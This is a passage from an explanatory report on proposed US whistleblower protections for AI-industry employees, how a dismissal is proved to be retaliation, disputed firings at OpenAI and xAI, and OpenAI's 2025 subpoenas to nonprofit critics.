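*Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026) reported on 17 November that Congress was expected to deal with the defence bill in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the new Congress. As of early December, there was no known vote on the whistleblower amendment. Any bill that the present Congress has not passed when it ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and Grassley and Coons would then have to reintroduce theirs.

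### The Great American AI Act draft

The U.S. House's *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (2026), dated 2 June, is at an earlier stage than the Senate bill, since lawmakers circulate a discussion draft for comment before they introduce a bill. The draft's whistleblower section copies the Senate bill's lists of protected people and recipients, complaint procedure and remedies. However, it defines an "AI violation" only as a breach of federal law, omitting the Senate bill's separate categories for dangers and security lapses.

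The draft may still protect reports of dangers indirectly. It also protects "any other lawful disclosure or protected conduct" under two paragraphs of the law for federal employees, which cover substantial and specific dangers, breaches of any law, and refusals to obey unlawful orders. If courts applied those paragraphs to private companies, the draft would protect more than the Senate bill does, because an employee could report a danger without showing any failure to respond to it. But a court might decide that paragraphs written for federal employees don't protect anyone else. The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Trahan's office mentions only reports of violations of federal AI law, which favours the narrower reading. Congress could remove the doubt by writing the danger standard into the section.

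The draft would also give employees more legal violations to report. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish and follow a safety framework, and all frontier developers would have to report critical safety incidents to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. The center would also have to open a confidential channel for incident reports from the public. An insider could presumably use it, but the draft would require the center to review only reports from developers.

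### Which state protections would survive

The U.S. Senate bill would not displace state law, so an employee in New York could bring state claims, federal claims, or both.

The three-year suspension in the U.S. House draft applies only to state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, so it should not affect the general whistleblower statutes. It also exempts laws about what happens after a model is deployed.

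It is harder to tell whether the draft would preempt SB 53's whistleblower section. A developer could argue that the section specifically regulates development because it applies only to companies that train the largest models. An employee could reply that it regulates how employers treat staff and does not restrict how the company trains models. The employee's argument seems slightly better when her report concerns a model already in use, because the draft preserves state laws on deployed models. Illinois and Connecticut, which copied parts of SB 53, would face the same dispute.

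SB 53's duty to follow a published safety framework is more clearly at risk, because the draft defines development to include safety decisions made before deployment. Employees might lose little if that duty were displaced, because the draft would create a similar federal duty and California's general statute already protects reports of federal violations. California employees would lose more if Congress also displaced SB 53's whistleblower section, which protects warnings about catastrophic risks that break no law and provides for an anonymous internal channel and monthly updates. The draft has no equivalent of the channel or the updates.

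The federal framework duty and the restriction on state laws would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them, but the draft's ban on retaliation has no expiry date.

### Proposed amendments

The AI Whistleblower Initiative and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment, a think tank, want Congress to pass the Senate bill, preferably after strengthening it. Gitau and colleagues set out the two organisations' proposals in July 2026. Four of the proposals address pressures that are especially strong in the AI industry.

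In *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Sen. Coons's office (2025) blamed restrictive severance agreements and NDAs for deterring reports to the government. The bill would not penalise a company for imposing such a contract, but would only stop the company from using it to defeat the rights of someone who had already reported. Gitau and colleagues would forbid any agreement that an employee could reasonably understand as restricting protected reports, as SEC Rule 21F-17 does for securities violations.

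The ban on silencing contracts would need an agency to enforce it, because an employee who stays silent has suffered no retaliation to complain about. Gitau and colleagues also propose fines, but their draft text applies them only to violations of the bill's existing ban on retaliation, so Congress would have to extend them to silencing contracts.

Many researchers who test models before release work for independent organisations, sometimes under unpaid partnerships with the developer. Gitau and colleagues interpret the bill as not protecting these researchers from the developer, because the developer is not their employer. They propose covering anyone whose written agreement gives them access to a non-public AI system or related safety information.

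Congress fixed a similar problem in 2010, when it extended the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's whistleblower protections to employees of listed companies' subsidiaries. The Labor Department had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 complaints under the act, many because the employee worked for a subsidiary. The proposed change for AI would still leave out academics who test public models through ordinary accounts. It might also lead cautious developers to invite fewer testers, although those that need outside tests to reassure customers or regulators could not cut back very far.

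Gitau and colleagues would explicitly include equity in the back pay that the bill doubles. If a court treated the cancelled shares as back pay too, the engineer in the example could receive $5.68 million, twice her whole loss. In August, Sayidali and colleagues suggested a simpler change, adding a sentence that names taking back equity as a form of retaliation.

The federal bill would not protect a researcher who reported that her employer had broken California's rules on safety frameworks, unless the report also described a danger, a security lapse or a federal violation. Gitau and colleagues would also protect reports of violations of state AI laws, and would name state regulators and attorneys general as recipients.

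Their other proposals include:

- presuming that punishment within 90 days of a report is retaliation, unless the employer proves otherwise;
- fining organisations up to 1% of worldwide revenue per violation, which would be $50 million for a company with revenue of $5 billion;
- imprisoning individuals who knowingly retaliate for up to a year, or up to five years if the employee had disclosed a serious danger;
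- treating the withdrawal of visa sponsorship as retaliation, and letting affected employees stay and work in the country while their complaints continue;
- allowing court orders that protect an employee's job during the case;
- protecting people who go public when official channels have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious.

The visa proposal addresses a harm that money cannot repair, since an employee may have to leave the country before she wins her case. The case for new court orders is weaker than it looks because the aviation procedure already allows the Labor Department to order an employer to reinstate an employee before the final decision, though employers can resist such orders in court. Prison terms would deter individual managers in a way that company fines cannot, but they would also make the bill harder to pass and could discourage managers from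 dismissing a whistleblower for real misconduct.

### Employers' objections

Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, warned in June 2025 that companies could face complaints about allegedly biased algorithms, safeguards someone considers insufficient, "or other subjective concerns". It advised companies to preserve internal messages about AI risks, revise their NDAs and train managers to handle reports. It noted that the bill could cover every employer that uses AI tools, as well as the companies that develop them.

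The bill would cover a hospital that buys an AI diagnostic system, although it excludes common products with AI built in, such as word processors. Its reference to federal violations "committed during" AI development is even broader. Read literally, it could include an ordinary overtime violation by a team that was training a model. Congress could fix this by requiring a real connection between the violation and the AI system.

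The objection that the bill is vague is partly valid too, mostly because of the word "appropriately", which the bill's supporters also want to remove. If that word were removed, employers would still have to judge whether a danger was substantial and specific, but they could consult decades of rulings on federal employees.

Companies could also object that a report about weak security might help a thief, for example if an employee described an unfixed flaw in an ordinary email to a congressional office. The bill protects disclosures to any of the 535 voting members of Congress and does not require a secure channel. However, the bill protects only lawful acts and does not cover publication, which limits the risk. Congress could reduce the risk further by setting up a secure channel for reports about model weights.

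Critics could also object that the new act would overlap with existing law. One dismissal could lead to claims under the act, a state statute and, at a listed company, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Courts try not to compensate the same loss twice, but the company might still have to defend itself in several proceedings. However, an employee who reports a danger that breaks no law and involves no fraud may have no other claim if her state lacks a law like New York's or Illinois's.

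## Proving that a dismissal was retaliation

Even if a law covers an employee's report, her employer can still dismiss her. She then has to sue or complain to an agency, and under most whistleblower statutes she must show four things:

- she made a protected disclosure;
- the people who dismissed her knew or suspected that she had made it;
- she suffered harm, such as losing her job;
- the disclosure helped cause the harm.

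The harm from a dismissal is usually obvious, but retaliation is harder to prove as the cause because the employer will almost always give another reason and holds most of the evidence.

### The contributing-factor test

Wallen Lawson worked for the paint manufacturer PPG, looking after its products in Lowe's stores in Southern California. He often missed his sales targets, and in spring 2017 PPG put him on a performance improvement plan. According to Lawson, that same spring his supervisor began ordering him to tint slow-selling paint in shades no customer had requested. Lowe's would then have to sell it at a deep discount, and PPG would not have to buy it back. Lawson complained twice, anonymously, to the company's ethics hotline and told the supervisor he would not take part. PPG investigated and eventually stopped the practice, but Lawson still reported to the same supervisor. Some months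 later the supervisor recommended firing him, and PPG did.

A federal judge rejected Lawson's whistleblower claim without a trial because he had not shown that poor performance was a pretext, meaning a false reason that hides the real one. An appeals court then asked California's Supreme Court whether he needed to show that. Justice Kruger (2022), in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc.*, answered for a unanimous court that he did not. Claims under California's general whistleblower statute have two steps:

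1. The employee must show that her disclosure was, more likely than not, a contributing factor in the dismissal.
2. The employer must then show by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons.

Lawson could therefore win even if his performance was poor, provided that his complaints also contributed to the dismissal. The court decided only which test applied, not whether PPG had retaliated. SB 53 uses the same two steps.

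Clear and convincing evidence must show that something is highly probable, though courts do not set a percentage. Suppose a jury thinks there is a 60% chance that an engineer's report contributed to her dismissal, and a 60% chance that the company would have dismissed her anyway. She wins, because she has to show only that her claim is more likely than not, while the company has to meet the higher standard. If the company had to meet only the same standard as her, it would win on the same evidence.

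PPG objected that the test would let too many meritless claims go to trial. Kruger replied that employers can still raise the second step before trial, and that companies should complain to the legislature if they find the first step too easy.

### Murray v. UBS

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act has nearly the same test. Trevor Murray, a research strategist at the bank UBS, had to certify that his reports on mortgage-backed securities were independent. He told his supervisor that two leaders of the trading desk were pressing him to skew the reports. The supervisor, who had recently given him a strong review, told him to write what the business wanted and later recommended removing him from his job. UBS fired him. Murray won at trial, but an appeals court threw out the verdict because the jury had not been required to find that UBS acted with retaliatory intent.

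In February 2024 the US Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision. Justia's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024) explains that the court took "retaliatory intent" to mean something like hostility, which the statute does not require. Employment Law Worldview's *U.S. Supreme Court Holds SOX Whistleblowers Not Required to Show Retaliatory Intent* points out that even if UBS had thought Murray would be happier in a job without certification duties, his complaint would still have contributed to his dismissal.

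Murray, who had sued in 2014, lost his award anyway. The trial judge had told jurors that a contributing factor was anything that "tended to affect in any way" the decision to fire him. In February 2025 the appeals court ruled that the factor "must actually cause or help cause the termination decision", and that merely influencing the decision was not enough. The ruling cancelled a $903,300 verdict and $1.77 million for legal bills, according to Claims Journal (2025). Murray argued in his petition to the Supreme Court (*Murray v UBS Securities Petition*, 2025) that eight other federal appeals courts used the looser definition. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 24 November 2025 (SCOTUSblog, *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC*, 2025), leaving the disagreement unresolved.

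According to the ABA Banking Journal (2025), he also argued that the stricter definition prevents employees from relying on evidence such as close timing and the employer's knowledge of the report. That seems too strong, because jurors can still infer from such evidence that a report actually helped cause a dismissal. But the ruling makes it easier for an employer to argue that the evidence is insufficient.

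The difference could matter for AI employees because the pending Senate bill borrows its procedures from the aviation law whose wording the courts interpreted in Murray's case. If Congress passed the bill, an engineer in New York, where the stricter definition applies, might need more evidence than one in California. Kruger's opinion in *Lawson* quoted the looser definition with approval.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner and OpenAI

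Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. OpenAI fired him in spring 2024. Woo and Palazzolo, citing a person with knowledge of the matter, reported that the company had fired him and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information.

In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in June 2024, Aschenbrenner said he had written an internal memo calling OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing its model weights or key algorithmic secrets. By his account, he sent the memo to a couple of board members after a major security incident a few weeks later, and the human resources department gave him a formal warning for doing so.

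According to Aschenbrenner, the alleged leak was a different document, a set of ideas about safety that he had shared with three outside researchers for feedback after removing a reference to a future computing cluster. When he asked what was confidential in it, the company pointed to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence by 2027–2028. He said the company also accused him of being unforthcoming during its investigation and of discussing policy with outsiders in ways it disliked. But he said it told him that the security memo was the reason it was firing him instead of just warning him again.

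OpenAI representative Liz Bourgeois told The New York Times that Aschenbrenner's concerns did not lead to his dismissal, according to CryptoSlate. She added that OpenAI had dealt with the security incident and told its board about it before he joined. Aschenbrenner says the incident happened a few weeks after he wrote his memo, when he already worked at OpenAI. Either they mean different incidents or one of them is wrong, and dated company records would probably show which.

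If a jury had believed Aschenbrenner about what OpenAI told him, he could easily have proved that the memo contributed to his dismissal. However, he might not have shown that the memo was a protected disclosure. Weak security does not necessarily break the law, and California had not yet passed SB 53. He also told Patel that OpenAI had no obligation to keep him on staff.

There is no known lawsuit or official finding about his dismissal. By October 2025 he was running a $1.5 billion hedge fund, according to a *Fortune* profile by Goldman (2025), so a claim for lost pay might be worth little to him.

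### The OpenAI executive dismissed in January 2026

Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice president of product policy, opposed the company's decision to allow sexual content in ChatGPT, a feature known as "adult mode". OpenAI fired her in early January 2026, after a leave of absence. The company maintains that she sexually discriminated against a male employee, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”*. She told The Wall Street Journal that this allegation was "absolutely false", as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague* reports. There is no known lawsuit, or official finding about the alleged discrimination or retaliation.

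OpenAI's explanation would be much more convincing if the male colleague complained before Beiermeister objected to adult mode. If he complained afterwards, he might still have been sincere, but a jury would want to know whether anyone had encouraged him. A jury would also want to know who investigated the complaint and how OpenAI had treated other executives accused of similar conduct.

Beiermeister would also need to show that she made a protected disclosure. An argument about whether ChatGPT should produce sexual content is a product dispute, but a warning that children would receive it might concern a breach of the law. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost no one can prove that Beiermeister's dismissal was retaliation. That is true of outsiders, but if she sued, discovery could give her access to the company's messages about her.

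### Devin Kim's allegations against xAI

Devin Kim joined xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, in April 2024. xAI promoted him that December and dismissed him on 15 September 2025. He sued xAI and its owner, SpaceX, in a California state court on 9 June 2026. His account comes from his lawyers' filing, Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight's *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), and no court has tested it. The companies did not immediately respond to requests for comment, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). As of early December 2026, there was no known ruling and no known public answer from either company.

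Kim alleges that from December 2024 he repeatedly complained about Grok's lack of safeguards. He says his supervisor, the xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba, replied that "AI safety is useless". In June 2025 Kim began testing Grok for racial and political bias with Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser. He sent a written report to the legal department in August. On Friday 12 September he briefed Elon Musk, who allegedly told him that Ba could not name a single rubric used to evaluate xAI's models. Ba fired Kim the following Monday evening, shortly before a planned presentation to the company's leaders, and said the safety project was "not working out".

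| What must be shown | What Kim alleges | Evidence that could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Protected disclosure | He reported racial bias and the risk that Grok would help people make weapons, and believed that xAI was breaking the law | The August report and his earlier messages |
| Knowledge | He complained to Ba directly, and Ba received the report | Emails, access records and Ba's testimony |
| Harm | He lost his job and equity that had not yet vested | Dismissal papers and the vesting schedule |
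| Causation | Ba fired him three days after the briefing and kept changing the reason | Ba's messages about Kim, and testimony from Ba and Hendrycks |
| xAI would have dismissed him anyway | The stated reasons were false | Performance records, or a plan to end the project that predates his reports |

Kim may find it hardest to show that he made a protected disclosure. California's general statute protects reports of suspected breaches of law. SB 53 cannot help him because the governor signed it two weeks after his dismissal. Kim cites a federal law against giving people information about making weapons, but it applies only if the provider knows that the recipient intends a violent crime. A chatbot that explained bomb-making to anyone who asked would be dangerous, but xAI might not know what any particular user intended.

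Kim also cites a section of California's Government Code under which nobody "should be discriminated against" in the design or use of AI. xAI could argue that the section states a policy, not a rule that a company can break. It may help Kim more with his separate claim that the dismissal violated public policy.

His consumer-protection argument looks stronger. If xAI told customers that Grok was unbiased while its own tests showed otherwise, an employee could reasonably suspect false advertising. That suspicion would be enough if he had reasonable cause for it when he made his reports. He sent the August report to the legal department, which suggests that he saw a legal problem, but the report's wording will matter more than where he sent it.

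In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler in public posts. Kim regards this as proof that his warnings were right, while xAI blamed bad code. The episode makes his concerns about bias look reasonable, but it does not show that he had reported a breach of the law.

The clearest breach Kim alleges is that Ba misrepresented a new coding model in August 2025 to avoid tests required by EU rules, until Musk intervened. But Kim does not claim to have reported this, and the California statute refers to federal, state and local law, so it might not have protected a report about EU rules.

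If Ba received the August report, Kim can easily prove knowledge. Causation depends more on witnesses. Kim says he phoned Hendrycks during the dismissal meeting, and that Hendrycks said there was no basis for firing him. Hendrycks allegedly argued with Ba again later that night, and told Kim that Ba had repeatedly changed his reason for the dismissal. Shifting explanations are strong evidence that an employer is hiding something. However, xAI's lawyers would probably question Hendrycks's impartiality, because he co-founded the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that named Kim its president the week before Kim sued.

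Ba may have had other motives. He might have resented Musk's criticism or thought the project was a waste of time. Neither would necessarily clear xAI, because Kim's reports could have contributed to both. Kim also alleges that xAI fired him partly to stop his equity from vesting. That would not be retaliation for his reports, but it would be a poor defence because xAI would need a legitimate reason for dismissing him.

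xAI could also point to Kim's cheerful farewell post of 3 October 2025, which *TechCrunch* quoted in *xAI sued for firing an engineer who raised alarms about Grok safety*. It is weak evidence, because people looking for work have good reason to be polite about their last employer. Kim says he wrote to Musk on the night of his dismissal to ask for his job back. If that message linked the dismissal to his safety reports, it would show that he did not invent the connection later for a lawsuit.

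### Timing, written warnings and comparable cases

A dismissal soon after a report suggests that the report caused it. Section 98.6 of California's Labor Code, which Kim also relies on, presumes retaliation if the employer acts within 90 days of the protected conduct, though the employer can rebut this. But timing can mislead when raising concerns is part of someone's job. Kim alleges that he complained in June, July, August and September 2025, so almost any dismissal that summer would have come soon after a complaint. It would be stronger evidence if Ba had praised Kim's work until he saw the August report and criticised Kim's work afterwards. A long gap doesn't rule out retaliation, since a manager can wait for an excuse.

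Written warnings help an employer most if they describe specific failings and predate the report. Even then, it matters who wrote them. Lawson's supervisor took part in most of the evaluations that counted against Lawson, including some made after Lawson had complained about the supervisor. After a report, a company may also start recording small lapses that it used to ignore. But an employee who expects to be fired for poor work may make a report to gain protection. Aschenbrenner's warning would help his case rather than OpenAI's if, as he says, OpenAI gave it to punish him for going to the board.

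Good reviews and promotions make a sudden claim of incompetence harder to believe, but they do not rule out later misconduct. Murray had a strong review, and Kim and Aschenbrenner had both been promoted.

In *Murray*, the Supreme Court said the second step is to determine whether the employer would have treated an otherwise identical employee the same way if that person had made no report. Such an employee seldom exists. Izmailov, whom OpenAI dismissed at about the same time as Aschenbrenner, is an uncertain comparison. His dismissal would support OpenAI if he had shared a similar document and had never criticised the company's security. But Woo and Palazzolo could not establish what either man had leaked, and Izmailov had also spent time on the safety team. Aschenbrenner says colleagues shared safety ideas with outside researchers "all the time". That would support him if their documents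 were as sensitive as his and OpenAI knew about them.

OpenAI's dismissal of three more safety researchers in October 2026 is also ambiguous. The company might enforce its rules on sensitive information against everyone, or mainly against its critics. To find out which, an investigator would also have to count the people who broke the rules and kept their jobs.

Suppose that 40 employees shared similar documents, and that ten of them had criticised the company. If the company dismissed three of the ten critics and one of the other 30, it would have dismissed 30% of the critics and about 3% of the others. If it had picked four of the 40 at random, the chance that three or more were critics would be about 4%. Only someone with access to personnel files could find the real numbers.

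### Why outsiders rarely learn the truth

Many disputes go to private arbitration, where even the result usually stays secret. Kim has asked for a jury, but if his employment contract contains an enforceable arbitration clause, xAI could ask the judge to send the case to an arbitrator. The public might then never learn whether his detailed accusation was upheld. The Senate bill would prevent companies from forcing the claims it covers into arbitration.

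Most cases that go to court settle before a verdict. A company might settle a weak claim to avoid legal fees and embarrassing discovery, or a strong one to avoid losing, so a settlement alone usually does not show whether the claim was strong. Kim filed his suit three days before SpaceX's planned stock market listing. A company about to go public has a reason to settle quickly, whatever the merits of the claim.

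Companies have good reasons not to discuss why they dismissed someone. They may need to protect the privacy of the person who complained, and a careless statement could lead to a defamation suit, so silence is not an admission of retaliation. But a company can also publicise an accusation while keeping the evidence private, and outsiders then can't check either the accusation or the former employee's denial.

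Even after a verdict, the public may not know why the employee was fired. Managers can have several reasons for a dismissal and may not know which one mattered most. An employee who wins has shown that her report was one of the reasons, though perhaps a minor one. If Kim lost because his reports did not concern a breach of law, the court might never decide whether Ba fired him for raising safety concerns.

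## OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofit groups in 2025

AI companies can't fire outside critics, but they may seek documents from them for a lawsuit. In 2025, during its legal fight with Elon Musk, OpenAI sent subpoenas to at least seven nonprofit groups. It asked whether Musk was behind them, and asked many of them for a complete list of their funders and their files on OpenAI's corporate plans. OpenAI calls this routine fact-finding, while several of the groups call it intimidation.

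### Musk's lawsuit, the restructuring and SB 53

Musk helped launch OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and gave it $38 million. In 2023 he founded a competitor, xAI. Early in 2024 he sued OpenAI for betraying its founding aims. He withdrew that suit, filed a new one in federal court in August, and later added Microsoft as a defendant. He also asked the court to stop OpenAI from converting into a for-profit business, according to Fortune (2025).

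Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused Musk a preliminary injunction on 4 March 2025. In her *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*, she called such relief "extraordinary and rarely granted". A few weeks earlier, Musk and a group of investors had offered $97.4 billion for a controlling stake in the nonprofit. She thought the offer undermined his claim that the conversion would do irreparable harm.

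OpenAI (2025) then filed counterclaims on 9 April, accusing Musk of a campaign of harassment and calling his offer a "sham bid". In August the judge ruled that Musk had to answer counterclaims about how he had promoted the bid in the media, as Mealey's *Musk Must Mount Fight Against UCL Counterclaims In OpenAI Suit, Judge Says* (2025) reports. The counterclaims gave OpenAI a reason to look for people who might be helping Musk, including people who knew nothing about the company's early years.

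By then the two sides were already fighting over evidence. When Musk asked the judge to strike out some of OpenAI's defences, the company called his motion a manoeuvre "to continue to frustrate discovery", according to Law360's *Some OpenAI Defenses Nixed In 'Over-Litigated' Musk Suit*. She struck out some of those defences, including the argument that Musk's own misconduct, or "unclean hands", should bar him from relief.

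Nonprofit groups instead opposed the conversion by lobbying the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities and had to decide whether to accept OpenAI's plan. Musk had made little progress with these officials. OpenAI's *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025), a court filing, records that California's attorney general refused in April to let him sue on the state's behalf.

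While California's legislators were still debating SB 53, OpenAI wrote to Governor Newsom's office suggesting that a company should count as compliant if it had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined a framework such as the EU's code of practice. *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025) describes this letter and the subpoenas to Encode, the bill's co-sponsor.

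In August 2025 OpenAI was in three disputes, over Musk's lawsuit, its restructuring and SB 53. Encode had opposed the company in all three, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell what OpenAI wanted from Encode's files.

### The seven groups

By 20 October 2025, seven groups had said publicly that OpenAI had subpoenaed them, according to Field's *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (2025).

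| Group | What it had done | Known role in Musk's lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| Encode | Co-sponsored SB 53 and joined two campaigns over the restructuring | Filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments |
| The Midas Project | Co-published *The OpenAI Files*, a critical report, and organised an open letter | Filed no brief |
| San Francisco Foundation | Asked California's attorney general to protect the nonprofit's assets | None reported |
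| Ekō | Campaigned to protect OpenAI's nonprofit mission | Filed no brief |
| Future of Life Institute | Campaigned on large-scale risks from AI | None reported |
| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology | Joined a campaign against the restructuring | Filed no brief |
| Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI) | Criticised the move to a for-profit model | None reported |

Encode's submission was an amicus brief, which lets someone outside a case advise the court. Michael Page, a former litigator who once worked at OpenAI, said that three other groups had filed nothing. He is not neutral, because he had collaborated with several of the subpoena recipients on a campaign against the restructuring, but court records are public and OpenAI could easily have corrected him.

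Neither side's explanation fully accounts for who received subpoenas. If OpenAI only wanted to know who was helping Musk in court, it had little reason to subpoena groups that had filed nothing in the case. Page joked that Delaware's attorney general, who had also filed an amicus brief, must have a subpoena on its way. But if OpenAI wanted to punish everyone behind damaging publications, it would probably have subpoenaed the Tech Oversight Project, which published *The OpenAI Files* with The Midas Project and had not reported a subpoena by late October.

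### How the subpoenas reached Calvin and Johnston

A sheriff's deputy came to the door of Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, one evening as he was sitting down to dinner, and served two subpoenas from OpenAI, one addressed to him and one to Encode. Krietzberg's *OpenAI’s Legal Battlefield* (2025) dates the visit to early August. Calvin says OpenAI wanted his private messages with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees.

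Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later said that OpenAI's outside law firm had used its standard vendor to serve the subpoena, that deputies often work part-time delivering legal papers, and that someone had phoned Calvin beforehand to arrange a time. If someone did call, the visit was less of an ambush than Calvin's description suggests. Either way, the use of a deputy reveals little about OpenAI's motives, because American litigants routinely pay someone to deliver a subpoena in person.

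Tyler Johnston is the founder and only employee of The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies. On 19 August he was travelling in California when his roommate texted him that a man was at their door in Oklahoma with legal documents. The man worked for Smoking Gun Investigations. Johnston received two 15-page subpoenas by email, one for himself and one for his organisation.

Johnston told The Verge that he would not have minded a question about Musk's money, and that OpenAI could have looked up his group's tax filing, which showed income of less than $75,000 the year before. He objected to the rest because, in his view, OpenAI was effectively asking for a list of every journalist, congressional office, former employee and member of the public his group had spoken to about the restructuring.

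Full compliance would have exposed people who had never joined the dispute. *The OpenAI Files* drew partly on confidential conversations with former OpenAI employees and others close to the company. Neel Nanda, the Google DeepMind researcher who signed the Right to Warn letter, raised the same concern about Encode. He thought current and former OpenAI staff had probably talked to Encode about SB 53.

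Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin thinks saved the three-person group thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. He later wrote on X that the episode was the "most stressful period of my professional life". A $20,000 legal bill would have taken more than a quarter of The Midas Project's annual income.

Johnston also described a longer-lasting effect of the subpoenas. He tried to buy legal insurance after receiving them, and he says every insurer refused, with at least one explicitly citing the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. The Ars Technica article *OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics* adds that the insurers were reacting to news coverage. Johnston speculated that making a group uninsurable might be another way to constrain its speech.

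The only evidence for the refusals is his word, but they are plausible, since an insurer has good reason to avoid a customer who seems close to being sued by a very rich company. They do not show that OpenAI intended or even foresaw the result.

### The magistrate's order of 29 August

Calvin later wrote that a magistrate judge had "chastised" OpenAI over its conduct in discovery. The judge did criticise OpenAI, but the dispute was about Musk's bid and Meta, not the nonprofits.

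Musk had sought help with the bid from Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. OpenAI asked the court to make Meta hand over its documents about OpenAI's restructuring and any bid for the company. Meta replied that OpenAI should get the relevant documents from Musk and xAI, and that its own communications about the restructuring were irrelevant, as CTV News reported. Musk's lawyers said OpenAI already had their documents about the bid and called the rest "expansive discovery" with no bearing on the current phase of the case. OpenAI said its requests were targeted and covered "weeks, not years", according to Malay Mail (2025).

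Koenig (2025), in *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*, reports that the magistrate blocked further discovery into Musk's bid and made OpenAI wait for evidence about any part Meta and Zuckerberg had played. Field quotes what is almost certainly the same order. The judge had earlier allowed OpenAI to pursue evidence about Musk's attempts to acquire the company, but was reconsidering after seeing how much discovery OpenAI was "attempting to drive through this opening".

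The order was a rebuke, because the judge thought OpenAI was stretching a limited permission too far. As reported, though, it only postponed one line of inquiry. It imposed no penalty and did not decide whether OpenAI could demand a nonprofit's donor list or its files on SB 53.

Calvin was careful to say that the criticism concerned OpenAI's discovery "more broadly". The newsletter post *OpenAI #15* by thezvi, which reproduces much of the public argument, is less careful. In remarks addressed to Kwon, it says that a judge had admonished OpenAI for going too far in efforts like its demands on Encode. The order and those demands overlap only in that OpenAI had also asked Encode about the bid and contacts with Meta, so Encode could have cited the order if those requests had come before a court.

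### OpenAI's reasons and the groups' replies

The San Francisco Standard reported the first subpoenas in September. Calvin held back most of the details until Newsom signed SB 53, because he did not want the story to become a fight between Encode and OpenAI. On 10 October he published a long thread on X. Kwon answered the same day and later added a second statement.

Kwon started with Encode's brief, which made it one of the first outside groups to support Musk, an OpenAI competitor, in his lawsuit against the company. Kwon believed Musk wanted to damage OpenAI for his own financial benefit. He found it odd that an AI safety group would side with Musk, and wanted to know whether Encode was working with OpenAI's commercial rivals, which is a reasonable question for a company in a lawsuit.

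But Encode had reason to oppose OpenAI's conversion without Musk's involvement. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, an AI researcher, replied that most people in AI safety were sceptical of the conversion. Encode's brief also addressed the narrow question of whether blocking the conversion would serve the public interest, and the judge had refused to block it five months before the subpoena arrived.

Kwon gave a different reason for subpoenaing groups that had filed nothing. He said that after Musk sued, several organisations had run campaigns backing Musk's opposition to the restructuring, some of them "suddenly newly formed like the Midas Project". The Midas Project replied in October 2025 that it was 19 months old, which means it was founded around March 2024, within weeks of Musk's first lawsuit. The timing gives Kwon's remark some basis, but it is weak evidence of secret funding. The group also said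 that it had never spoken to Musk and that it had described OpenAI as "saintly in comparison" with xAI.

OpenAI's second concern was its critics' funding. Kwon said Encode had not fully disclosed its funders. Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, told the San Francisco Standard that the critics kept dodging questions about their funding and that their backers might own valuable stakes in competitors, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*. Calvin replied that Musk did not fund Encode and had never spoken to it. Page added that Encode's brief already included funding information.

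Kwon and Page may both be right, since such briefs normally disclose who paid for them but not all of the group's donors. O'Leary's argument also applies to funders other than Musk. If an investor in another AI company had given money to Encode, journalists and legislators might reasonably want to know, but that information would not help OpenAI prove that Musk was harassing the company.

The chair of CANI lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC. OpenAI treated the company as a possible link to Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla, but its owners, an elderly couple, said they had named it after the street, which used to be Tesla Street.

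The San Francisco Foundation says it told OpenAI at a meeting months before the subpoena that it had no relationship with Musk. A litigant does not have to accept an informal denial from someone who might be helping the other side. But OpenAI also asked the foundation for everything it had on the company's structure and governance. Judith Bell, the foundation's chief impact officer, called this "clearly a fishing expedition" into the foundation's strategy on OpenAI's conversion.

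Kwon also defended the subpoenas as "a routine step in litigation". He pointed out that a subpoena does not accuse anyone of wrongdoing, and said a group without relevant information could say so. Groups could give that answer to the questions about Musk, but one that had spent months campaigning about OpenAI's governance could hardly say that it had no documents on the subject.

Page wrote that it was "HIGHLY unusual" to subpoena a nonprofit for filing an amicus brief. Timothy Lee, a journalist who had covered such cases for 20 years, said he had never heard of a company behaving like this and called the tactics scorched-earth. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, thought that description "extremely hyperbolic." James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told The Verge that requests like these might suit a fight between two giant companies but were "really oppressive" for small nonprofits.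 These are professional impressions, and nobody in the exchange offered figures on how often companies subpoena such groups.

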